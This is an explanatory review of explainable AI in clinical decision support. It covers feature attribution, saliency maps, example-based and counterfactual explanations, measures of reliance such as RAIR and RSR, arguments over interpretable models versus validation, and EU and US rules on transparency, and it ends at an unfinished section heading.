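# Explanations from health AI: what clinicians and patients need, and whether explanations change what they do

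## Kinds of explanation and how their effect is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or advice about their patients. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a US government web page, lists alerts, reminders and guidelines as forms of it. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, from the federal office for health information technology, adds order sets for particular conditions, summaries of a patient's data and help with diagnosis. All of these need computer-readable medical knowledge, data about the patient, and a program that combines the two in time to be useful.

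Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, date the first such systems to the late 1950s, when they ran on rules. If a rule raises an alarm because a patient's potassium is above a limit, a doctor can look up the limit somebody chose and disagree with it. Newer systems often use machine learning, in which a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the records of past patients. A deep neural network has so many of these numbers that reading them all would not tell a doctor why one patient scored high.

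People call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that this can mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. A vendor could end the secrecy by publishing the formula, but that would not make a complicated function any simpler.

A model explanation is information shown with an AI output to account for why the model produced it. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the output and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the other, and in technical tests some popular methods produced convincing pictures that had little to do with the model.

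### What the user sees

The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction. It usually appears as a short list or bar chart showing, for example, that high creatinine raised the predicted risk and normal blood pressure lowered it. MyRiskSurgery, a system that estimates the risk of complications after an operation, gave physicians the three inputs that contributed most to each score. When the input is text, the software colours the words that counted for or against the answer. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the most common method of feature attribution.

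For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, a heat map over the scan that marks the regions with the most effect on the model's output. In the basic form, software calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel's brightness would change the output, and shows the sensitive pixels in warm colours. Grad-CAM, a common variant, does this for coarser regions, and researchers have used it widely on chest X-rays. These maps show only where the model was sensitive. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a warm patch over the left lung has to guess what the model picked up there.

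Example-based explanations show other cases beside the present one. A system may retrieve past cases with known diagnoses, or it may show prototypes, which are typical parts of images from the training data. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues built a prototype model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of the head. The model compares parts of the new image with 65 stored patches and combines the weighted similarities into an estimate. The clinician sees the comparisons as pairs of pictures, presented as "this looks like that". Sixty-five pairs would be far too many to look at, so the researchers removed weak connections from the model. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the calculation on average, up from 42%.

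A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the model to give a different answer. For example, if a patient's creatinine had been normal, the model would have put him in the low-risk group. One sentence is enough to explain a change in laboratory values, but for a scan, a second model has to generate the altered image. Nicolson and colleagues note that there is little guarantee that such an image will make clinical sense.

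Language models can write out reasons for their answers. Researchers call this a chain-of-thought explanation when the reasons are given as a sequence of steps. It reads much like a colleague's note in the file, which can make it too easy to trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier work that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely.

Cited sources are a different kind of explanation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for dermatology questions that searches a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, searches again if it has not found enough, and then writes an answer with links. The links offer grounds for a medical claim but do not show how the model produced it. The answer may not reflect the retrieved text, even when the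 citations look relevant. But unlike a heat map, a link gives the physician a source to read.

### Explanations added afterwards and models that people can read

Most of these displays are post-hoc explanations, which developers produce by running a separate procedure on a model after training it. More than 80% of the 31 human evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed used post-hoc methods. Rudin objects to these methods partly because an explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would make the black box unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in one case out of ten, and the clinician cannot tell which cases those are.

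The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. Linear models and small decision trees are the usual examples, but there are others. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. Its score is the sum of a constant, one term for each of 46 inputs, and one term for each of ten selected pairs of inputs. Each term can be drawn as a graph. The graph for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over, and a doctor who thinks the curve is wrong can redraw it. The model separated patients who died from those who survived slightly better than a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read (0.857 against 0.846, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

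Caruana and colleagues chose pneumonia because a rule-learning program in the 1990s, trained on similar records, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than average. A model that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers at the time assumed that their neural networks had learned the same pattern and could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they used logistic regression, which was less accurate. In the 2015 model, anyone can see the asthma term and delete it.

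Readability is a matter of degree. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and the pneumonia model has 56 graphs. These graphs give a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all patients, and they suit someone auditing the model at a desk. A clinician with a few minutes to consider one patient is more likely to want a local explanation, which covers only the prediction for that patient. Feature attribution is the standard way to provide one.

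### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a simple additive form:

prediction = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + … + contribution of input M

or, in symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M. The baseline φ₀ is the model's average prediction, the number one would give for a patient about whom one knew nothing. Each φ after that is the amount by which one input moves the prediction up or down.

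Take an invented patient. She is 82, has poor kidney function, spent time in hospital last year and has normal blood pressure. An invented model puts her risk of returning to hospital within 30 days of discharge at 28%, and its average prediction is 10%. The display reads:

| Item | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 |
| Age 82 | +7 |
| Poor kidney function | +9 |
| Hospital stay last year | +5 |
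| Normal blood pressure | −3 |
| **Predicted risk** | **28** |

The baseline and the contributions always add up to the prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Individual contributions such as +7 are harder to work out because inputs interact. Suppose that in this model the hospital stay always adds 5 points and normal blood pressure always subtracts 3, whatever else is known, but the effects of age and kidney function depend on each other. The prediction is 10% with neither of them, 14% with age alone, 16% with kidney function alone, and 26% with both. If age is added first, it contributes 4 points and kidney function contributes the next 12. If kidney function is added first, it contributes 6 and age contributes 10. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age gets (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 and kidney function gets (12 + 6) / 2 = 9.

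Four inputs can be arranged in 24 orders. For the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data, the number of orders has 58 digits, so the software takes shortcuts, either sampling the orders or using the structure of a particular type of model. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software also needs a way to represent an unknown input. It usually averages over values from other patients, often assuming that the inputs are independent of one another, though age and kidney function clearly are not. A different way of filling the blank can give the same patient different bars.

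Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive way of dividing a prediction among a model's inputs has three properties: the parts sum to the prediction, an absent input receives nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. This proof is the main mathematical argument for SHAP. It concerns how the model's output is divided and does not show that the output is any good.

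SHAP also doesn't show what makes patients ill. The +9 in the table does not mean that treating the woman's kidneys would take nine points off her risk. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, illustrates this with simulated subscribers to a software product. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because heavy users both find bugs and need the product. SHAP displayed this pattern correctly, but adding bugs would not help the company keep customers. The same problem applies to the asthma rule. A SHAP chart for a neural network trained on those pneumonia records would probably show asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. That would accurately describe the network, but it would be dangerous to take it as a description of the disease. Some medical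 papers that use SHAP now warn against interpreting its values causally, including *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026).

### Trust and reliance

Researchers can measure an explanation's effect by asking people what they think of the system or by observing what they do with its advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured trust by asking participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from 1 to 7. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Someone may distrust a bank adviser but still take the advice because it seems the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding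 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between questionnaire scores and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. A study that reports only higher trust therefore provides rather little evidence about whether an explanation changed people's decisions.

AI advice is sometimes wrong, so more reliance on it is not automatically better. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and the tendency to do so is called automation bias. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

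When the decision is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a sonographer judges a fetus to be 30 weeks old, the model estimates 26 weeks, and the sonographer settles on 27. The weight of advice is (27 − 30) / (26 − 30) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the clinician kept the original estimate, and 1 means the clinician adopted the model's. Negative values occur when people move away from the advice, and values above 1 when they overshoot it. When the two initial estimates are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes meaningless, so Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases in which the clinician and the model initially differed by less than a week.

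The formula does not include the true answer, so it cannot show whether a weight of 0.75 was wise. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also check whether the model or the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth. If the model was closer, moving towards it counts as appropriate reliance and failing to move counts as under-reliance. If the model was further off, moving towards it counts as over-reliance. This classification does not depend on the accuracy of the final estimate. For example, if the true age was 29 weeks, the sonographer's first estimate of 30 was better than the model's 26, so any move towards the model counts as over-reliance, even a move of one week that gives exactly the right answer.

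### RAIR and RSR

Many clinical decisions are choices between categories, such as benign or malignant, and for those Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that researchers have since taken up widely. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

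Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite situation:

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer / all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and both should be high. They have to be reported together because either one alone is easy to maximise. A doctor who accepts every recommendation has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a doctor who ignores the system has the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 1 on both, since some AI errors are random and give a person no way to recognise them.

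RAIR and RSR both leave out cases in which the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start. If a radiologist sees a fracture, the AI agrees and the report says fracture, nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. An older method measures how often people's final answers matched the AI's when it was right and when it was wrong. This method gives the AI credit for that fracture, and it counts a shared mistake as over-reliance even if the doctor would have made it alone. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI led to abandon a right answer and a person who never had one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that took the older view and ten that took the view behind RAIR and RSR, so the same reported rate of "over-reliance" can mean different things in two studies.

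The newer measures require participants to answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Of the 22 experiments, 20 had such a multi-step design. This often differs from practice, where a clinician may open the file with the AI's result already on the screen. People who have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice may well defend it harder.

An invented example shows why the adoption of right advice (RAIR) and the resistance to wrong advice (RSR) matter more than overall accuracy. A clinic has 1,000 cases. In 200 of them the AI is right and the clinician, working alone, is wrong. In 50 the clinician is right and the AI is wrong. In the other 750 both are right or both are wrong, and for simplicity the explanation changes nothing there. Adding an explanation raises RAIR from 60% to 75% and lowers RSR from 80% to 50%.

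| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (of 200) | 120 | 150 | 30 more correct |
| Wrong advice resisted (of 50) | 40 | 25 | 15 more errors |
| Correct decisions in these 250 cases | 160 | 175 | 15 more correct |
| Right answers abandoned for wrong ones | 10 | 25 | 15 more |

Accuracy over the 1,000 cases rises by 1.5 percentage points, so the explanation would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But harmful reversals, in which a clinician gives up a right answer for a wrong one, rise from 10 to 25. The clinicians also become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without the explanation, they follow 60% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, a gap of 40 percentage points. With it, they follow 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. Their accuracy rises because they follow the AI more often and the AI is right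 in most of the cases where they disagree with it.

The gain disappears in a setting with 100 cases of each type. The same shift in behaviour then yields 15 more correct decisions from right advice and 30 more errors from wrong advice, a net loss of 15 correct decisions. Because this explanation lowers resistance to wrong advice by 30 points and raises adoption of right advice by 15, it breaks even when cases of the first type are twice as common as cases of the second. This arithmetic counts all errors equally. If the first clinic's 15 new errors are missed cancers and its 30 corrections spare people an unnecessary follow-up visit, the explanation does more harm than good there too.

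Experiments have found RAIR and RSR moving in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher with example-based explanations than with feature attributions, but RSR was lower with example-based explanations than with no explanation. Chanda and colleagues found a similar split between answers whose citations physicians judged supportive and answers whose citations they did not.

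Researchers choose the mix of cases in an experiment, and the overall accuracy depends heavily on that choice. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86% accuracy, but they picked the 16 reviews for each participant so that the advice was wrong in half of them. A random draw would have supplied about two wrong recommendations per person, too few to measure how well participants resisted wrong advice. RAIR and RSR carry over to a clinic more easily than overall accuracy does, provided that people there respond to advice as the participants did. Even then, someone has to count how often the clinic's own doctors and model disagree, and which of them is right.

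## Arguments and laws on whether medical AI must explain itself

Doctors use many treatments that nobody can fully explain, yet patients expect doctors to give reasons for their advice. Writers on medical AI disagree about which practice software should follow. Some think developers owe clinicians and patients an explanation. Others would put the effort into testing. Some want hospitals to use only models whose workings people can follow, and some value an explanation only where it helps the user check the answer. Laws in Europe and the United States draw on several of these views but rarely entitle a patient to the reasons behind a particular result.

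### Explanations as something owed to doctors and patients

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) make the broadest case for explanations, starting with consent. A patient who agrees to an MRI scan doesn't need to know the physics, but the doctor has to convey the basic principle and the risks. They think the same holds for AI advice, and that a doctor should at least be able to explain what the system's inputs and outputs are and how it learned from examples to turn one into the other.

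Amann and colleagues also argue that explanations help when a doctor and the software disagree. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient can safely go home, but the software rates him as high-risk. If the software gives no reasons, the doctor can only defer to it or ignore it. If it gives reasons, she may notice that the score is based on a mistyped laboratory value. Amann and colleagues admit that this works mainly for systematic errors, such as those that arise when a patient differs from the people in the training data. Random errors are much harder to spot. They also point out that AI could explain an individual result, which doctors can't do for a blood test even though they know the general chemistry behind it.

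Explanations also matter for responsibility. A doctor who cannot question a system may follow it simply to avoid blame. And a patient who cares most about avoiding suffering may not want advice from a system tuned for survival, so he needs a way to find out what it was tuned for.

The main objection is that the explanations are often not the real reasons for the AI's output. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, say that post-hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding" because they describe a simpler model that imitates the black box, not the black box itself. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. Babic, Gerke and colleagues also argue that these explanations do little to help assign responsibility, because a modern system may contain several black boxes and an investigator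 who wants to know what went wrong would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgments, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, a doctor needs a functional understanding of the system, which includes predicting how its output would change if the inputs changed. An explanation can help with that without reproducing the computation. They would add what other writers have called institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, why anyone should trust those designers, and what they did to avoid bias.

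The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing. A doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions and learn over the years whose reasons are worth listening to, but she can do neither with a heat map. Still, the objection weakens some of Amann and colleagues' arguments more than others. The two things they want a doctor to explain for consent are facts about the whole system, which a leaflet could state without any post-hoc method. Settling a disagreement about one patient does require an explanation of one prediction, and there a convincing but false explanation could do real damage.

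### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but it is still uncertain why it works. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

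Babic and colleagues would treat AI much like a drug. Many physicians know little about the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a pill, but they can reasonably prescribe it because they know that the agency and other experts examined it. Babic and colleagues therefore want well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk AI devices, that measure how a system performs when its intended users operate it. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

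Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, likewise recommend rigorous validation within and across institutions, because they doubt that current methods can explain decisions about individual patients. The same year, the philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this position a theoretical basis, arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process behind it is reliable. Testing, robustness checks, expert knowledge and a track record can establish that reliability, they say. They add that reliability alone does not settle whether the doctor should act on the output.

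People who hold this view also worry that explanations do harm. Babic and colleagues think users may build a misleading story from an explanation, or become overconfident because the reasons look simple.

However, a validation study reports how often a model is right across many patients, while a doctor has to decide about one patient, who may differ from those in the study. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-ray images. It performed much worse elsewhere because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for intensive-care patients. They argue that explanation methods let developers find such faults before clinical testing begins. They also argue that doctors' use of unexplained treatments doesn't justify leaving out an explanation where one is possible.

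Defenders of testing can fairly answer that a test at other hospitals exposed the problem with the Mount Sinai model, although the poor results alone would not have revealed the machine's role. Developers can use both methods. Babic and colleagues object to regulators making explanations a condition of sale, but not to researchers using them to improve a system.

People may also fail to act on advice from a system that has tested well. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Less than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of these. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the patient's chances, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. On recorded calls, the system recognised more of the cardiac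 arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised no more arrests than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

The system gave no reasons, and an earlier assessment had named lack of trust as a possible cause. But it also produced many false alarms, which is reason enough to ignore an alert. It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped a dispatcher who had seconds to read it. Amann and colleagues concluded that each system needs its own assessment that considers the users, the setting and the role of the advice in the decision. That is more cautious than the general requirement the 2020 paper defended, and the two papers share some authors.

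The need for an explanation also depends on how much the AI decides. Blackman's review of the arguments on both sides found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. Even Babic and colleagues make an exception for fairness. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets dialysis when machines are limited, they would use a readable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy, so that everyone can know the rules in advance.

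### Readable models and the asthma rule

Rudin would extend that exception to high-stakes decisions generally. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. Few black boxes would probably meet that standard.

She denies that readable models are generally less accurate. With structured data, such as a table of laboratory values, she finds little difference between methods once the data are well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then correcting them.

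Her main cautionary example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 entries. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient lives alone but could be unable to tell whether a black-box score already reflects that.

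Supporters of readable models most often cite the pneumonia project, in which the asthma rule led researchers to give up their neural networks for logistic regression, which was considerably less accurate. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, with 0.5 again meaning chance. Intensive care was one reason for the asthma pattern, but Caruana (2017) explained in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also often sought care sooner.

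Removing asthma from the networks' data would not have made them safe to use, because other entries in the record, such as wheezing, could have carried the same signal. The readable model that Caruana's team built later suggests that the networks had probably learned other patterns of the same kind. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk. Prompt treatment probably explains these patterns too. The model's graph for age also had jumps at round numbers, which Caruana attributes to human habits and policies. The graph was wrong above age 100, and he corrected it by forcing the risk to keep rising.

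One can object that the model made no mistake. Caruana himself calls it correct for a health insurer, since asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often under the care they received. It would have been a mistake to use the model to decide who gets that care. On this reading, the case shows only that people should validate a model for the exact decision they want it to support.

But ordinary validation would have missed the danger, because it checks predictions against records the model has not seen, and in those records, too, the asthmatics had received intensive care and survived. Using the pattern would have improved the model's score. Only a trial in which some asthmatics went home untreated would have exposed the problem, while anyone who looked at the model's asthma term could have seen it. This seems to be the best argument for looking inside a medical model before using it. It supports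 inspection by developers and hospitals, but has much less bearing on whether a doctor on the ward needs a chart with every prediction. A SHAP chart of the neural network might have revealed this one pattern as well as a readable model did.

The more serious objection to Rudin's rule is that it may reduce accuracy. Babic and colleagues agree that simple models do well on tables with a modest number of meaningful entries, but expect them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. Using a readable model harms patients if it misses tumours that a black box would find, and one critic called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reply that a blanket preference for the most accurate black box may also lead to deaths, because AI benefits patients only through how doctors and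 patients respond to its output.

Rudin answers that designers can make even image models partly readable, for instance with prototypes, and in 2018 she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her answer applies to less of medical AI now that doctors also use large language models, which have no readable substitute. But it still seems reasonable to ask the seller of a risk score based on thirty laboratory values why a simpler model would not do.

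### What a heat map leaves out

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software flags a nodule on a lung scan and gives an 87% probability of cancer. A heat map marks the area that most influenced this estimate. The patient asks why the software gave that result, and the radiologist realises she can't explain it.

The heat map shows the clinician which part of the image influenced the model, but the patient wants to know what the model found there. A ragged edge on the nodule, the nodule's density, or a blood vessel running beside it could all produce the same warm patch. Ghassemi and colleagues make this point with a chest X-ray that a model labelled as pneumonia. The hottest part of the map might reflect cloudy lung tissue, which would be a good reason for the label, but it might equally reflect the outline of the heart or a texture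 created by the way the machine took the image. The clinician tends to assume that the model detected whatever she would have noticed herself. If there is an obvious abnormality under the warm patch, she may treat the map as confirmation even though it gives her almost no information.

The saliency maps of the husky photo for the labels "husky" and "flute" show a related weakness. Rudin explains that saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, and that this can happen even with a model that is always wrong. Researchers demonstrating a method usually show only the map for the correct label. A reader then sees a map centred on the dog beside the word "husky" and thinks well of both the map and the model.

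A map can still show that a model relied on the wrong part of an image. If it highlights a printed marker in the corner of the film, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the result. The objection therefore applies mostly to maps that highlight a sensible place, which are also the ones most likely to reassure a doctor. Researchers have separately tested whether the maps reliably mark the right place at all.

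### Explanations that let the user check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that much of this debate is about the wrong property. For a single decision, Fok and Weld argue, an explanation needs to help the user check whether the answer is right, and it matters little whether it also describes the model correctly.

They illustrate this with a maze. Suppose an AI is asked whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can check it in a few seconds by following it with a finger, no matter how the AI found it. Computer science has similar problems, which may take an enormous time to solve even though anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. This kind of explanation can make even an AI that is less accurate than the person helpful, because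 the person accepts the paths that work and solves the remaining mazes alone.

In a few medical tasks, an explanation lets the doctor check the software's advice. If the software advises against an antibiotic and shows a 2019 note recording an allergic reaction, the doctor can read the note. But suppose it gives an 82-year-old woman a 28% risk of returning to hospital, with a chart showing that her age added seven points and her kidneys nine. The doctor can't tell from the chart whether 28% is right. She can confirm the woman's age, but beyond that she can only judge whether the reasons sound sensible.

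Fok and Weld give two reasons why a sensible-sounding explanation is a poor test of whether a model's answer is correct. A model can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, which makes the error more persuasive. If it gives a bad reason for a correct answer, a careful doctor may reject the answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the case from scratch and saves no time.

Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. They look for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. By their account, all five results with checkable explanations showed it. Three of the other 24 seemed to, but people in those studies did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable when they already knew the studies' results.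 Only one of the 29 results concerned treating patients, and it did not show complementary performance.

A critic could also object that medicine seldom allows the kind of checking the theory requires. Often nobody knows whether a diagnosis was right until a biopsy comes back, and a prediction about next month can't be checked yet. Fok and Weld largely accept this, but reply that checking comes in degrees and that an explanation can be useful if it only makes checking easier, as a drawing of 90% of the path through the maze would. They also allow for other uses of explanations, such as debugging and audits, where faithfulness does matter. Their claim covers only a person deciding about one case, but most medical software presents its explanations in that situation.

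Fok and Weld also object to how reliance is measured. RAIR and RSR score following the AI as right or wrong according to how the case turned out. Fok and Weld ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They would call reliance appropriate when the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. Courts judge doctors similarly, by whether the decision was reasonable when they made it. But a researcher then has to establish what the user could reasonably have expected, which is harder than counting right answers.

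### European law

The European Union's AI Act divides its duties mainly between a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Much diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require providers to build in an explanation method. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its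 output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Neither article gives patients anything directly.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer has to answer, so a patient would ask the hospital, not the software company. Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and medical devices become high-risk by a different route. Ankolekar reads the Act more broadly, as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. The list does include software that sorts emergency calls or emergency patients, software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and risk assessment for health insurance. A patient whom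 a program moved to the back of an emergency queue could therefore probably invoke Article 86, but the patient with the lung nodule probably could not.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so Articles 13 and 14 will not apply to most diagnostic software until 2028. Article 86 is in another part of the Act, but it relies on the high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help patients much before the end of 2027.

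Until then, patients must rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand a human review and contest the outcome. Other articles give the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

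In a hospital, a doctor nearly always makes the formal decision, so the processing is not solely automated. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. If the doctor simply goes along with the software, the patient would get no independent judgment and would also have no right to know how the software produced its result.

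The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap somewhat, in cases about credit. In 2023 it ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff almost always follow a risk score, though a court would have to look closely at what the staff really did. In 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court said that a meaningful explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court also suggested that it could help to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

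### American rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and its recommendations must go to health professionals. It must also enable those professionals to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision.

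That last condition comes close to what Fok and Weld ask for. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, describes what a professional would need in order to review a recommendation, including the intended use and patients, the inputs, a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the validation results. The professional should also be told about anything particular to the patient, such as missing information. A bar chart of contributions would give only a small part of this information. In an emergency, a professional is unlikely to have time to review anything, so the agency does not regard software for such decisions as meeting the condition.

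The FDA previously held that software fell outside the exemption if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, partly because a single answer invites automation bias. In its 2026 revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Professionals may therefore see single recommendations more often, which makes it more important that they review the basis for them.

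None of this requires a device to explain itself. A company whose software fails the last condition can still sell it, but must go through the FDA like other device makers. Software that reads scans never qualifies for the exemption, even if it provides good heat maps. In effect, American law lets reviewable reasons partly replace FDA scrutiny. This gives some weight to Babic and colleagues' worry, because an explanation that only seems to show the basis of a recommendation could let a program avoid the tests that would expose its faults.

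Electronic health records fall under separate rules. The federal office ONC certifies record software, and hospitals need certified products to take part fully in some federal payment programmes. From January 2025, the office's HTI-1 rule, issued at the end of 2023, required developers of certified software to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These "source attributes" include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in outside validation. The rule required 13 attributes for simpler tools based on published evidence.

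People often compare such a list to a nutrition label on food. It describes the tool in general but doesn't explain why a particular patient scored high, so it is more useful to a hospital committee choosing a product than to a doctor in the middle of a consultation. This kind of transparency fits the argument of Babic and colleagues well. In December 2025, however, the office proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would drop the source attributes as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in its contract with the vendor.

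## Technical tests of whether explanations describe the model

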